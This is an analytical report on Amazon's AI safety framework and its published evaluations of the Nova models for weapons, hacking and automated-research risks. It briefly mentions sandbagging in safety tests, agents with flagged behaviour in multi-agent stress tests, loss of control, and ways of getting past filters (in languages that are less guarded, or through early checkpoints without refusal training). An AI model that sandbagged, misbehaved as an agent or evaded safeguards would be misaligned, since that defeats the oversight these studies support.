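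*Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety*, published on the company's research site, Amazon Science, was more confident, saying that Premier "comes out on top" in outside stress tests and red-team exercises. A model can do well in such tests by refusing more requests than its rivals, so a good result doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the filters on, because customers use the model that way and the tests are then closer to what most of them will experience. Amazon had also promised a safeguards evaluation, so it would have been odd to skip these tests. But Amazon owns the model and could also have given its testers a version without filters. Removing the trained refusals would have taken more work. Amazon could, for example, have tested a copy of Premier from before that stage of training.

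### Was Premier too weak to be dangerous?

The best argument for Amazon's verdict is that Premier wasn't capable enough for these flaws in the testing to matter. Neowin's *Amazon unveils Nova Premier, its most advanced yet underwhelming model* called it underwhelming at launch, and Amazon's own figures support that view. On the seven text benchmarks Amazon used to compare Premier with two leading models of early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 beat it on all seven and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it on six, though sometimes by very little. On hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Premier scored 57.1%, Claude 68.0% and GPT-4.5 71.4%. In a separate test of fixing real software bugs, Premier scored 42.4%, a little above GPT-4.5 but 20 points below Claude. Claude ran without its optional reasoning mode in all these tests, so its lead could have been larger.

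Amazon's competitors were therefore already offering the public models that were mostly more capable than Premier. If those models hadn't made it easy to build weapons, a weaker one probably wouldn't either. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* records that Amazon has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train Premier, so outsiders have little besides benchmarks for making such a comparison.

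This argument is hardly needed for automated research. A model whose submissions fail or fall well short on individual engineering tasks can't run a whole research programme, with or without a filter. The argument matters more for hacking, where Premier's low solve rate is consistent with middling ability. The small sample and the filters seem unlikely to have hidden an ability to find valuable new flaws and automate the attacks.

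Amazon also kept the weights on its own servers. If the verdict had been wrong, the company could have tightened the filters or withdrawn the model, though it couldn't have recovered instructions Premier had already given.

The argument is weakest on biology, because general ability and knowledge of pathogens don't always go together. Amazon would have to show that Premier was also behind its rivals on tests of dangerous biology, but Krishna and colleagues give no scores for any named rival on those tests. They compare Premier only with Nova Pro, which it beat on all four benchmarks. Premier was probably still below the threshold, since incomplete answers to written questions fall far short of guiding a beginner to a working weapon. But Amazon released it after an exploratory study of 120 prompts had found expert-quality answers and unreliable refusals, and didn't publish any measurement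 of how much those answers would add to what a beginner could find with a search engine.

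## 2025: how outside assessors compared the framework with others

Outsiders who compared Amazon's framework with other developers' commitments mostly placed it in the middle, though they couldn't rerun Amazon's tests of Nova Premier. The framework has nearly all the usual parts, and its account of computer security is the most detailed of the twelve published policies. But several other developers say more about when they will test again, who oversees the executives and how staff can report a breach.

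### The usual parts

METR included Amazon in its comparison of twelve policies in March 2025, a month after the framework came out. In December, METR published a new edition with later versions of some policies and passages from the relevant European and Californian rules. It looks for nine elements: capability thresholds, security for the weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, accountability, and a way of updating the policy.

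Amazon has eight of the nine and lacks only the conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, have all nine. Magic, a coding start-up, has seven; xAI has six; the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver have five each; and Cohere has four.

METR marks each element as present or absent, so a one-sentence mention counts as much as three pages of detail. Amazon, for example, gets credit for a testing timetable even though it doesn't specify an interval between tests.

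The three dangers in Amazon's framework are also the three that METR finds most often in such frameworks. Google DeepMind adds misalignment and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI also lists abilities that it studies but has not yet set thresholds for, such as deliberately doing badly in safety tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers must consider: CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Amazon's framework does not cover manipulation, and its only threshold related to loss of control is the one for automated research.

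METR had helped to improve Amazon's framework by commenting on a draft, and it later reviewed some of the tests of Nova Premier. This involvement matters little for the comparison, because METR listed elements rather than grading Amazon, and readers can check the list against the passages that METR quotes.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades AI developers. It first rated them in October 2024, before Amazon had a framework, using everything the companies had published. For its next ratings, covered in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* in July 2025, it read only the frameworks and scored them on 65 criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this method.

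The criteria come from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, if the company doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if its text could hardly be better. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two more checked the results for consistency.

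Amazon scored 18%, tying with Microsoft for sixth place among twelve companies. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%), and Cohere came last with 8%. All the scores are low, but even a company that adopted its rivals' best passage on every criterion would score only 54%.

| Part of the assessment | Amazon | Median | Highest score |
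|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 16% | OpenAI, 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 16% | 17% | OpenAI, 28% |
| Treating risks | 23% | 21% | Anthropic, 41% |
| Governance | 21% | 20% | Anthropic, 49% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | Anthropic, 34% |

Amazon scored highest on security against theft and tampering, with 74%. Microsoft was next with 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%, and xAI and Naver scored zero. Stelling and colleagues credit Amazon with naming its encryption standards and using mathematical proofs to check some of its software. Largely because of this score, Amazon also came first for describing protective measures in general, with 38%.

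Amazon came tenth, with 8%, for checking afterwards that a model's abilities and safeguards are still what the company believes them to be. It scored zero on how often it repeats its tests, on allowing for later improvements such as fine-tuning, and on monitoring whether safeguards still work. It also scored zero for internal audit, board oversight, having an executive risk officer, and giving staff a way to speak up. Amazon and four other companies scored zero for explaining why they left some dangers out.

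The published weights show how much each of these matters. Security accounts for about 3.2 of Amazon's 18 points. If Amazon had scored 40% on security, as Anthropic did, instead of 74%, its overall score would have been about 16%, level with xAI and NVIDIA. A board committee with the powers of OpenAI's and a testing schedule like Anthropic's would have added about 3.5 points and brought Amazon level with Meta. Amazon could have gained those points by adding two paragraphs to its framework, without learning anything more about what its models can do.

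Amazon's zero for how often it tests looks harsh, since it ties its tests to training, release and major updates, which satisfied METR. OpenAI also got zero there, while Naver got 90% for promising a test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Other marks look generous. Amazon got 75% for its rules on go/no-go decisions, although it doesn't say clearly which executives decide, and 50% for involving external auditors, although its outside experts test models and don't audit the company's compliance.

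G42's third place also needs some caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, and the criteria come from a risk-management model that SaferAI's staff had developed, so G42 probably knew what the assessors were looking for. The order of the leading companies also depends on the method. Meta finishes a point above Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it covers more than the text of a framework.

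The scores are also going out of date. Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. They mention version 3, from February 2026, in which Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do, but they did not score it. Anthropic's lead over Amazon may therefore be different today.

Stelling and colleagues take each framework at face value, so even a perfect score would not show that a company keeps its commitments. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Amazon published an evaluation of Nova Premier that its framework did not require. Neither fact affects the scores. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company should still document its practices publicly, so that a low score at least means the text describes poor risk management. That is reasonable, but 18% is a score for Amazon's written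 framework, and the company may be doing better or worse in practice.

### What Amazon discloses about a finished model

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to assessing developers' conduct, because it examines what they disclose about a particular model. It scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, from training data to the effects of a model after release. For Amazon, it assessed Nova Premier.

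The scores run from 14, for xAI and the image company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM, and the average is 41. Amazon is in a middle group of seven companies that average 36. Among the six developers that have been in all three editions of the index, Amazon is behind AI21 Labs and Anthropic but ahead of OpenAI and Meta. In 2023, by contrast, it was one of the three companies well below the average. Its score fell by only two points from 2024 to 2025, while the average fell by 17. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators with harder ones between those two editions, so a small fall may hide some improvement.

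Amazon disclosed the least about how it built Premier. Its entry, which Stanford CRFM publishes with the scores, shows that it earned 4 points on the first 25 indicators, covering training data and computing power. One point was for disclosing that it trained the model on AWS. Amazon answered several of the questions by saying that it "does not disclose this information publicly". It also earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, though Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records the same result for Google, OpenAI and three others.

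Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses disclose more than the rest. They put Amazon in this category with IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Those three took the top three places with an average of 78, and Amazon was far behind them. All five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, including Amazon, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one.

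Only a few of the 100 indicators concern safety framework topics, such as risk thresholds and protection against theft of the weights, so a company could write an excellent framework and still score badly by keeping its training data secret. Amazon has since published a summary of the data behind a later model. AI Accountability Lab's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) grades that summary section by section, and in the section headed "Document" it gives 88 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness. These scores are much better, but they cover a narrower subject and use a different scale.

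The best-known ranking of AI companies on safety, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), seems to leave Amazon out. Its top three are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute named those three, Meta and xAI when it discussed developers' updated frameworks in its summer 2026 edition. Being left out means Amazon avoids a bad grade, but also that fewer people compare its promises with its behaviour.

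### Five thresholds for biological weapons

None of these rankings shows whether Amazon has set its thresholds correctly. Stelling and colleagues say that a company can score well for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. The only way to find out is to compare the wording of the thresholds. The table uses the definitions that METR quoted in December 2025, and where a developer has several levels, it shows the one nearest to Amazon's.

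| Developer | Who gets the help | Help beyond what | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | Other public research or tools | Reliably producing and deploying a weapon |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated in the definition | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it |
| OpenAI, "High" | A novice with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known threat |
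| Google DeepMind | Someone with low to medium resources | What people could do without generative AI | More expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Microsoft, "High" | Someone of medium skill, or an expert | Not stated in the definition | Developing and delivering a known threat or, for an expert, a new one |

A model that helps biology graduates grow a known pathogen but is useless for spreading it would meet OpenAI's threshold, which covers only creating the threat. It would not meet Amazon's, which also requires help with deploying the threat, and probably not Anthropic's or Microsoft's.

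With the invented chemistry model described earlier, 22% of beginners complete a difficult synthesis, compared with 8% of those with only web search. If the model is equally useful for delivery, nearly tripling beginners' success would probably satisfy Anthropic's requirement that a model can "significantly help" such people and Microsoft's requirement that it give them "meaningful uplift". Amazon alone among the five requires that they succeed "reliably", and most of them still fail with this model. Amazon's threshold also requires the model to give expert-level, interactive instruction, so it is probably the hardest of the five to reach by helping beginners.

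The frameworks differ more on models that help experts. A model that helps a trained virologist design a highly dangerous new pathogen could reach the top level at both OpenAI and Microsoft. Amazon has no threshold for such a model unless it also helps amateurs, and Anthropic's higher level covered experts only as part of a state weapons programme.

Amazon's baseline may also make its threshold harder to reach over time. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, so competitors' progress can't reduce the uplift either company measures. Amazon doesn't say whether competitors' models count as existing tools.

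Amazon's framework is stricter in some ways. Its threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, while OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical threats and lists nuclear and radiological ones for further study. Amazon's threshold also applies to any CBRN weapon, whereas Google DeepMind's applies only where the expected harm is severe in scale. If Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" includes trained scientists, its threshold covers more people than OpenAI's "novice" does.

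Amazon's definition is also more concrete than Google DeepMind's. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's policy mentioned scientific protocols and self-replicating agents, but the September 2025 version refers instead to "uplift in reference scenarios", which means little to anyone who hasn't seen the scenarios. Stelling and colleagues lowered Google DeepMind's marks for this vagueness in the most important definition in its policy.

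### Does a developer behind the frontier need less detail?

The main complaint about Amazon's framework is that it isn't specific enough. Amazon doesn't say which safeguards a model must have once it crosses a given threshold. Stelling and colleagues make the same complaint about almost every developer. They say developers use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without explaining what would count as either, and promise to develop safeguards later instead of naming them now.

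Amazon's best defence is that its models have been less capable than its rivals'. Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of Amazon's AI models, acknowledged in June 2026 that they had not been at the frontier. His statement is consistent with Nova Premier's results, but not with Amazon's claim that the first Nova models had "frontier intelligence".

The defence is partly convincing. When a developer is far from building a model that can guide someone through making a weapon, a detailed plan for guarding that model would be mostly guesswork. A developer behind the leaders can also learn from their mistakes and copy the safeguards that worked. And if stronger models are already on sale, a weaker one usually adds little danger. Stelling and colleagues themselves suggest that developers of less capable models may face less pressure to write everything down.

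But the thresholds don't depend on how Amazon's models rank against others. If Amazon's models become able to guide a beginner to a biological weapon a year after the leading models do, Amazon will cross its own threshold while still behind the frontier. Being behind gives the company more time, which it could use to fill in the details.

An attacker may also prefer a weaker model. Suppose a leading developer's model is better at biology but its filters stop nearly every dangerous request, while a second developer's model is just good enough to be dangerous and its filters are easy to evade. An attacker would choose the second. Once a model is that capable, the quality of its safeguards matters more than its rank, so a developer behind the leader needs safeguards as good as the leader's.

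Other developers outside the leading group have also made specific commitments. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. G42 promises an external audit every year, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. Stelling and colleagues suggest that ambitious promises are easier to publish when nobody is pressing a company to carry them out. That may be true in some cases, but it doesn't justify Amazon promising less.

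The defence works better for some gaps than for others. Nobody yet knows how to turn a score on a biology test into a probability of catastrophe. A framework that combined every company's best passages would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, so Amazon's 16% partly reflects the state of the science. The same combined framework would score 75% on governance, because banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to run internal audits and risk committees. Amazon scored 21%. A company of its size certainly has auditors and a board, and it could explain what they do under the framework without any advance in the science.

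Amazon may have a legal reason for saying little. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is harder to break than a promise to retest every three months, and a breach is harder to prove. The law may therefore encourage vague drafting even though it is meant to make companies accountable. The fine would be trivial for Amazon, and the embarrassment of a proven breach probably matters more. The European code encourages precision by asking for "measurable" risk levels. Amazon's terms "reliably" and "material" don't meet that standard until the company says how it measures them.

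## December 2025 to January 2026: Nova 2 Lite and the record of published evaluations

Amazon launched the second generation of its Nova models on 2 December 2025 and published a full evaluation of one of them, Nova 2 Lite, eight weeks later. Amazon concluded that the model was below all three of the framework's thresholds. Nearly 800 people took part in the tests of weapons-related capabilities, a far larger effort than for Nova Premier, but Amazon published so little about those tests that outsiders can't check the conclusion. Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite appear to be the only models for which Amazon has published a full evaluation.

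### The Nova 2 models

Nova 2 Lite, which AWS sells for everyday work, was generally available at launch. Nova 2 Pro, the most capable model in the family, was available only in preview, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). Nova 2 Omni, which understands speech and generates both text and images, was also in preview, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview* (2025). AWS put no preview label on the fourth model, Nova 2 Sonic, which holds spoken conversations.

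Lite is the cheap model of the family, but it is well ahead of Premier, Amazon's flagship of seven months earlier. Amazon gives these scores, in per cent, in its technical report on the family, *Amazon Nova 2*:

| Benchmark | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite | Nova 2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 56.9 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 17.3 | 91.0 | 92.3 |
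| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 42.4 | 53.6 | 61.5 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 11.3 | 32.5 | 41.3 |

Much of the gain probably comes from extended thinking, Amazon's name for a feature that lets Lite, Pro and Omni work through a problem step by step before answering. Customers choose how much of this reasoning the model does. Rivals' best models still scored higher on most of these tests, so Amazon could again argue that its models added little to the capabilities already available. But after a gain this large, it couldn't rely on its evidence about Premier.

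### Biology and chemistry on paper

Krishna and colleagues published the evaluation of Lite on 27 January 2026. They used the same four weapons benchmarks as for Premier and added the virology test. They report Lite's best score from its three levels of thinking.

| Benchmark | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WMDP-Chem | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
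| ProtocolQA | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BioLP-bench | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Lite scores no higher than Premier on dangerous biology, and its five-point lead in chemistry could be due to chance, since its score has a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way. This is odd for a model that gained 23 points on general science questions, and Krishna and colleagues don't discuss it. Lite is probably a smaller model and may have memorised fewer laboratory details, or Amazon may have removed more hazardous material from its training data. Either explanation would be reassuring. But Lite may also have refused some of the questions, and if refusals count as wrong answers, as they presumably do, the scores would understate its ability.

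For one new test, experts collected images of the structures of 105 chemicals, some dangerous, some safe and some contested, and wrote a question about each. The model had to recognise the chemical, decide whether it should answer and, if so, answer correctly. Lite's accuracy fell between Pro's and Premier's, but it handled the dangerous questions more safely than Premier did. The accuracy score alone doesn't show much about how dangerous a model is, because a model can raise it either by knowing more chemistry or by declining dangerous questions.

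### The study with nearly 800 participants

Nemesys Insights took part again, this time with what Krishna and colleagues call a "large-scale, independent uplift study". For Premier, three specialists had marked the model's answers to 120 questions. The new study found that the model's help improved the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack, so people evidently worked on tasks with it.

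The study was probably a controlled trial, because an improvement implies a comparison with people who didn't have the model, and Amazon's framework defines uplift studies as controlled trials. But Krishna and colleagues don't mention a control group, and they also call the study a "red-teaming exercise", which normally has none.

They also omit who the participants were, what tasks they did, how Nemesys divided them into groups and how large the radiological uplift was. The group sizes matter more than the total because they determine how small an effect each comparison could detect. If Nemesys split 800 people evenly among the four types of weapon and gave the model to half of each group, each comparison would be between 100 people with the model and 100 without. If about 20% of people succeed, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8/100),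 or about 11 percentage points. The study could then easily have missed an increase in success with chemical weapons from 20% to 28%.

Nemesys concluded that Lite was below "the overall CBRN threshold". The word "overall" is puzzling, because enough help with radiological weapons alone would cross the threshold, whatever the other results. Krishna and colleagues call the radiological uplift "meaningful" but write in their conclusion that Lite "does not enable material uplift for weaponization". Both statements could be true, because a better plan is still far from a finished device. Without figures, nobody outside Amazon and Nemesys can tell how large that gap is.

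Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring in response. Krishna and colleagues don't report that anyone tested the stronger filters.

AWS's Service Card for the model, *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), had been more reassuring on launch day. In it, the company wrote that it saw "no indications" that Lite increases access to information about CBRN threats, compared with internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts. Few amateurs can hire a weapons expert, so a model could help them a great deal and still pass that test. The framework sets a stricter test, comparing the model with public research and existing tools. The card also covers only access to information, and a model can help with planning without revealing anything secret. The company's statement may be literally correct, but no customer would guess from it that a study had found, or was about to find, meaningful help with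 a radiological attack.

It isn't clear when Amazon learned of this. In the launch report, Amazon gave its conclusion about CBRN weapons with the words "while we continue our assessments". If Nemesys had already found the radiological uplift, Amazon left the most worrying result out of the card. If the finding came later, Amazon released Lite before its main weapons study was finished, although it had promised to evaluate frontier models before deployment. Early results may have been good enough to justify the release, and Amazon could still adjust the filters afterwards. Publishing the study's dates would show whether the finding came before the launch report.

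### Hacking

Nova 2 Lite scored above 85% on two public computer security question sets, about the same as earlier Nova models. It did 7.5% better than Nova Pro on the forty capture-the-flag challenges. That figure is presumably in percentage points, which would mean it solved three more challenges. The improvement came when the model had guidance, mostly on easy challenges.

In one puzzle, the model noticed that the encryption key used a single prime number instead of the product of two, which makes the key trivial to break, and wrote a program to decrypt the message. With guidance, it also got around a list of forbidden commands in some Python code. In a harder challenge, it found a flaw in how a program printed text, then mapped the relevant memory, but never produced a working attack.

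Krishna and colleagues again present some failures as good behaviour. In one challenge, Lite missed the flag because it said that a program stored certain data in 4 bytes instead of 8. They conclude from results like these that Lite's abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education", but the wrong byte count is a mistake that a more capable model wouldn't make.

The human testing was more realistic than it was for Premier. Amazon connected Lite to Hack The Box, a platform for practising attacks on simulated company networks, and used private challenges whose solutions the model couldn't have seen in training. Lite first worked alone. Where it failed, the testers gave it more context and let it try again. Finally, it assisted a person, which was the test that most closely matched the threshold.

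Krishna and colleagues report only one improvement, a "marginal" one in cloud security, "within 10% of human baseline". Their measure combined task complexity, efficiency and time saved, but they don't say how many people took part or how skilled they were. They also don't describe repeating the exercise in which Amazon's security staff asked Premier to find serious flaws in real open-source software. Practice networks contain deliberately planted flaws, so results on them are indirect evidence of whether a model can find new ones. As with Premier, they name no outside reviewer for the hacking evaluations.

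### Research without people

Lite attempted the same three engineering tasks as Premier and did better on one. After much trial and error, it made a training script run faster without breaking it. When repairing a damaged language model, it copied data between two models of different sizes and did not fix the resulting error, whereas Premier had at least worked out the model's dimensions. On the last task, it repeatedly redesigned a model that fills in missing words but never trained it.

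This is strong evidence that Lite can't replace Amazon's researchers, and METR agreed. METR's statement appears in its own words, which is an improvement on Amazon's summary for Premier. METR says it relied mainly on transcripts of these tasks and standard benchmark scores, both shared by Amazon. It doesn't mention rescoring the work by hand, which it did for Premier.

There are also no results for Lite from the simulation in which groups of AI agents worked towards a research goal, although Amazon mentioned such tests in the launch report and Krishna and colleagues refer to "multi-agent stress tests" in their introduction. The share of agents with flagged behaviour had nearly doubled from Pro to Premier, so a figure for Lite would have shown whether the increase continued.

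### Were the filters off?

After reviewing Premier, METR had advised Amazon to repeat some tests with the safeguards disabled. Krishna and colleagues don't say whether Amazon did so for Lite. METR writes that Amazon gave it information to help "rule out severe under-elicitation", meaning tests that badly understate what a model can do. That partly addresses the concern for automated research.

The filters seem to have been on during the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Krishna and colleagues write that the low results confirm "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which they could hardly do if Nemesys had tested the model without those systems. If so, the study, like the one of Premier, was closer to an evaluation of the safeguards than of the model's maximum capability.

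AWS says in the Service Card that Lite supports over 200 languages but that its guardrails are meant for only 15, including English, Arabic, Russian and simplified Chinese. A dangerous request in Polish may get past the filters more easily. Amazon's automated red teaming covered several languages, but neither the launch report nor the January evaluation gives results by language. This gap is serious if Amazon is also relying on filters to address the radiological finding.

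### The verdict

Krishna and colleagues declared Premier "safe for public release" in the abstract of their evaluation of that model. They made the same judgment about Lite, using the same phrase in that paper's introduction and conclusion but not in its abstract.

The introduction also attributes the judgement to the outside reviewers. But METR's published statement says only that Nova 2 Lite has not crossed the threshold for automated research, and METR gives no opinion on weapons or hacking.

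### What Amazon published for each model

In the framework, Amazon promised to publish information about its safety and security evaluations in connection with the launch of each frontier model. The table covers the models it has released since then. "None identified" means that no such document is apparent, though one may still exist.

| Model | Released | Service Card or model card | What it says about the thresholds | Full evaluation |
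|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 30 April 2025 | Technical report and model card | Below all three | 7 July 2025 |
| Nova Sonic | 2025 | None identified | None identified | None identified |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025 | Technical report and model card; Service Card | Below all three in the report; not mentioned in the Service Card | 27 January 2026 |
| Nova 2 Pro | 2 December 2025 (preview) | Same technical report | Below all three | None identified |
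| Nova 2 Omni | 2 December 2025 (preview) | Same technical report | Below all three | None identified |
| Nova 2 Sonic | December 2025 | Same technical report | Left out of the threshold tests | None identified |
| Nova Act | December 2025 | None identified | None identified | None of its own; Amazon calls the Lite results "indicative" |
| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | By August 2026 | None identified | None identified | None identified |
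| Nova 2.5 Sonic | By August 2026 | None identified | None identified | None identified |

The full evaluation of Nova Premier came out 68 days after the model's release, and that of Nova 2 Lite 56 days after. Neither delay breaks Amazon's promise, because the company published a short conclusion for each threshold in its technical reports. The Nova 2 report came out on launch day, according to the chronology in systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*.

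The delays still left customers using Premier for almost ten weeks before they could read that it had answered questions it should have refused, and Lite for eight weeks before they could read about the radiological uplift. By then many would have built products on the models. A careful paper takes time to write, but Amazon could have published the main findings in a paragraph on launch day.

Nova 2 Pro is the most important gap in the published evaluations. Amazon says it tested Pro in detail, with help from Nemesys and METR, and Pro is clearly better than Lite at fixing software and working from the command line. Those skills matter for hacking and automated research. Yet Amazon published the scores, the traces and METR's statement only for Lite. Krishna and colleagues promise reports on further Nova models "as they are made generally available", which lets Amazon wait as long as a model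 stays in preview. The framework ties the promise to a model's launch and makes no exception for previews.

For other rows, the absence of a report may be appropriate. The framework covers only frontier models, a term that Amazon doesn't define but that the Seoul commitments reserve for highly capable general-purpose models. No sensible definition would include an embeddings model, which turns text or pictures into lists of numbers so that software can search them, and which can't give anyone instructions.

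Sonic is a less clear case. It converses, so it can literally give interactive instruction, and Amazon calls it a foundation model. But it seems much less able than Lite. It fully followed 33% of the prompts in a spoken test of complicated instructions, compared with 71% for Lite in writing, though the scores aren't strictly comparable. Amazon tested Omni against the thresholds but not Sonic, which suggests that it tests only models built for general reasoning. That would be reasonable, but Amazon doesn't explain the choice. Krishna and colleagues add to the uncertainty by writing that the framework requires assessments for "every release".

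Nova Act operates websites on a user's behalf and runs on a custom version of Nova 2 Lite. Most of Lite's weapons results probably apply to Act too. The hacking results are less certain to apply, because Amazon adapted this version for browser tasks and claims 90% reliability on the tasks that early customers gave it. A short test of Act on web attacks would have been more useful than the assurance that Lite's results are "indicative".

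By August 2026, AWS was advertising the whole range as "built with principles of" the framework. A model could meet that description even if no one had tested it against a threshold.

### Nova Forge and the fine-tuning safeguards

On the same day as it launched the Nova 2 models, AWS announced the general availability of Nova Forge, a service that lets customers build their own models on top of Nova (AWS, *Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). The service gives customers much deeper access than ordinary fine-tuning of a finished model.

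AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* describes how the service works. A customer chooses a checkpoint, a copy of a Nova model saved at some point in its training. The checkpoint may come from the end of the first stage (before the model has learned what to refuse), from the middle of training, or from after the final stage. The customer mixes its own data with data selected by Amazon and trains the model further on AWS. The customer can also use its own test environment to reward the model for good results. The finished model runs privately on Bedrock.

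The framework's safeguard against malicious fine-tuning is meant to protect a model's alignment training, but an early checkpoint has not yet had most of that training, so the safeguard has little to protect. Customers who start from an early checkpoint must add the refusals themselves. AWS provides a toolkit for this and says that mixing in Amazon's data helps preserve the "safety benefits" of the original model, but it also lets customers adjust the settings for safety, security and sensitive content.

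Customers can also add back the kind of hazardous material that Amazon tries to keep out of its training data. A company that studies viruses, for example, could train a Forge model on its own laboratory records. AWS describes a customer using chemistry software to score the molecules that a model designs. A drug company would reward molecules that bind to a target and do little harm, but someone with other aims could use the same method to reward toxicity.

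None of this shows that Forge is reckless. Pharmaceutical companies have good reasons to want such a model, and a terrorist would find it a slow, expensive and conspicuous way to get help. Customers have to request a subscription, and their models run on AWS, where the company can cut them off. AWS describes a service that keeps training and hosting in its own cloud, and its head, Matt Garman, spoke of "open training", although ITPro's *Want to build your own frontier AI model?* calls the underlying models "open weight". Keeping the models in its cloud is a real safeguard, which Amazon gave up with Ergo because anyone can download it.

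Monitoring is weaker. AWS relies on automated classifiers, as it does on Bedrock, according to its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. A classifier would have trouble telling a vaccine laboratory's questions from a weapon-maker's because they share much of the same vocabulary. AWS doesn't explain in the launch post or the user guide how it vets customers who ask for early checkpoints.

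It also doesn't mention the Critical Capability Thresholds in either. The framework applies to frontier models "developed by Amazon", while AWS sells Forge as a way to "build your own frontier models". Amazon could therefore treat a Forge model as the customer's and leave it untested, even though Amazon did most of the training. In the Service Card, AWS already makes customers who customise Lite responsible for testing the result. Few of them could run a study with hundreds of participants, and they would have no reason to look for abilities their business doesn't need.

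Amazon could deal with much of this before a customer is involved by training an early checkpoint on the sort of biology or chemistry data a customer might bring and testing the result against the CBRN threshold. Krishna and colleagues don't describe such a test for Lite, which went on sale the same day as Forge.

AWS's user guide, *Amazon Nova Forge*, lists as an advantage of Forge that subscribers can use new Nova models "before they are widely available". The framework doesn't make clear whether such early access counts as public deployment. If it doesn't, the customers with the deepest access to a new model could also be the first to get it, before Amazon has published anything about its risks.

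## 2026: most Nova models wound down and Ergo released with open weights

In December 2025 Amazon put the teams behind Nova under new management. During 2026 it began to retire several of the models, including Premier, and released a new one called Ergo, whose weights anyone can download. The Nova models ran only on Amazon's servers, where the company could filter requests, fix weaknesses and cut off abusers. Amazon can't do any of this with a downloaded copy, so the safety of releasing Ergo depends almost entirely on how much harm it could help someone do without guardrails.

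### New management, fewer models

On 17 December 2025 Andy Jassy announced that Amazon's AI, chip and quantum-computing teams would form one group under Peter DeSantis. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* gives his title as senior vice president of foundational AI, custom silicon and quantum computing. Some people left as a result of the reorganisation. Amazon also closed its AGI lab, which was working towards artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities). Amazon had named the lab in the framework as one of its investments in safety, so the framework now refers to a lab that no longer exists. The closure broke no promise, because no threshold or test depended on the lab.

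The new structure also affects release decisions. Under the framework, the testers report a threshold crossing to the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model. For Ergo, that is presumably DeSantis, who is also responsible for Amazon's chips, and Amazon used the launch to advertise them. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, promoted Ergo by saying that people were "sleeping on" the company's silicon business, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). If Amazon had held Ergo back, DeSantis would have lost a showcase for the chips as well as a model. The security chief and the lawyers would still have received the same report, but the senior vice president is under more commercial pressure to release than was the case with Nova.

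It's also unclear who tested Ergo. Krishna and colleagues signed their evaluations as "Amazon Nova Responsible AI", while Ergo comes from a group called Frontier Model Research. The same people may still have tested Ergo.

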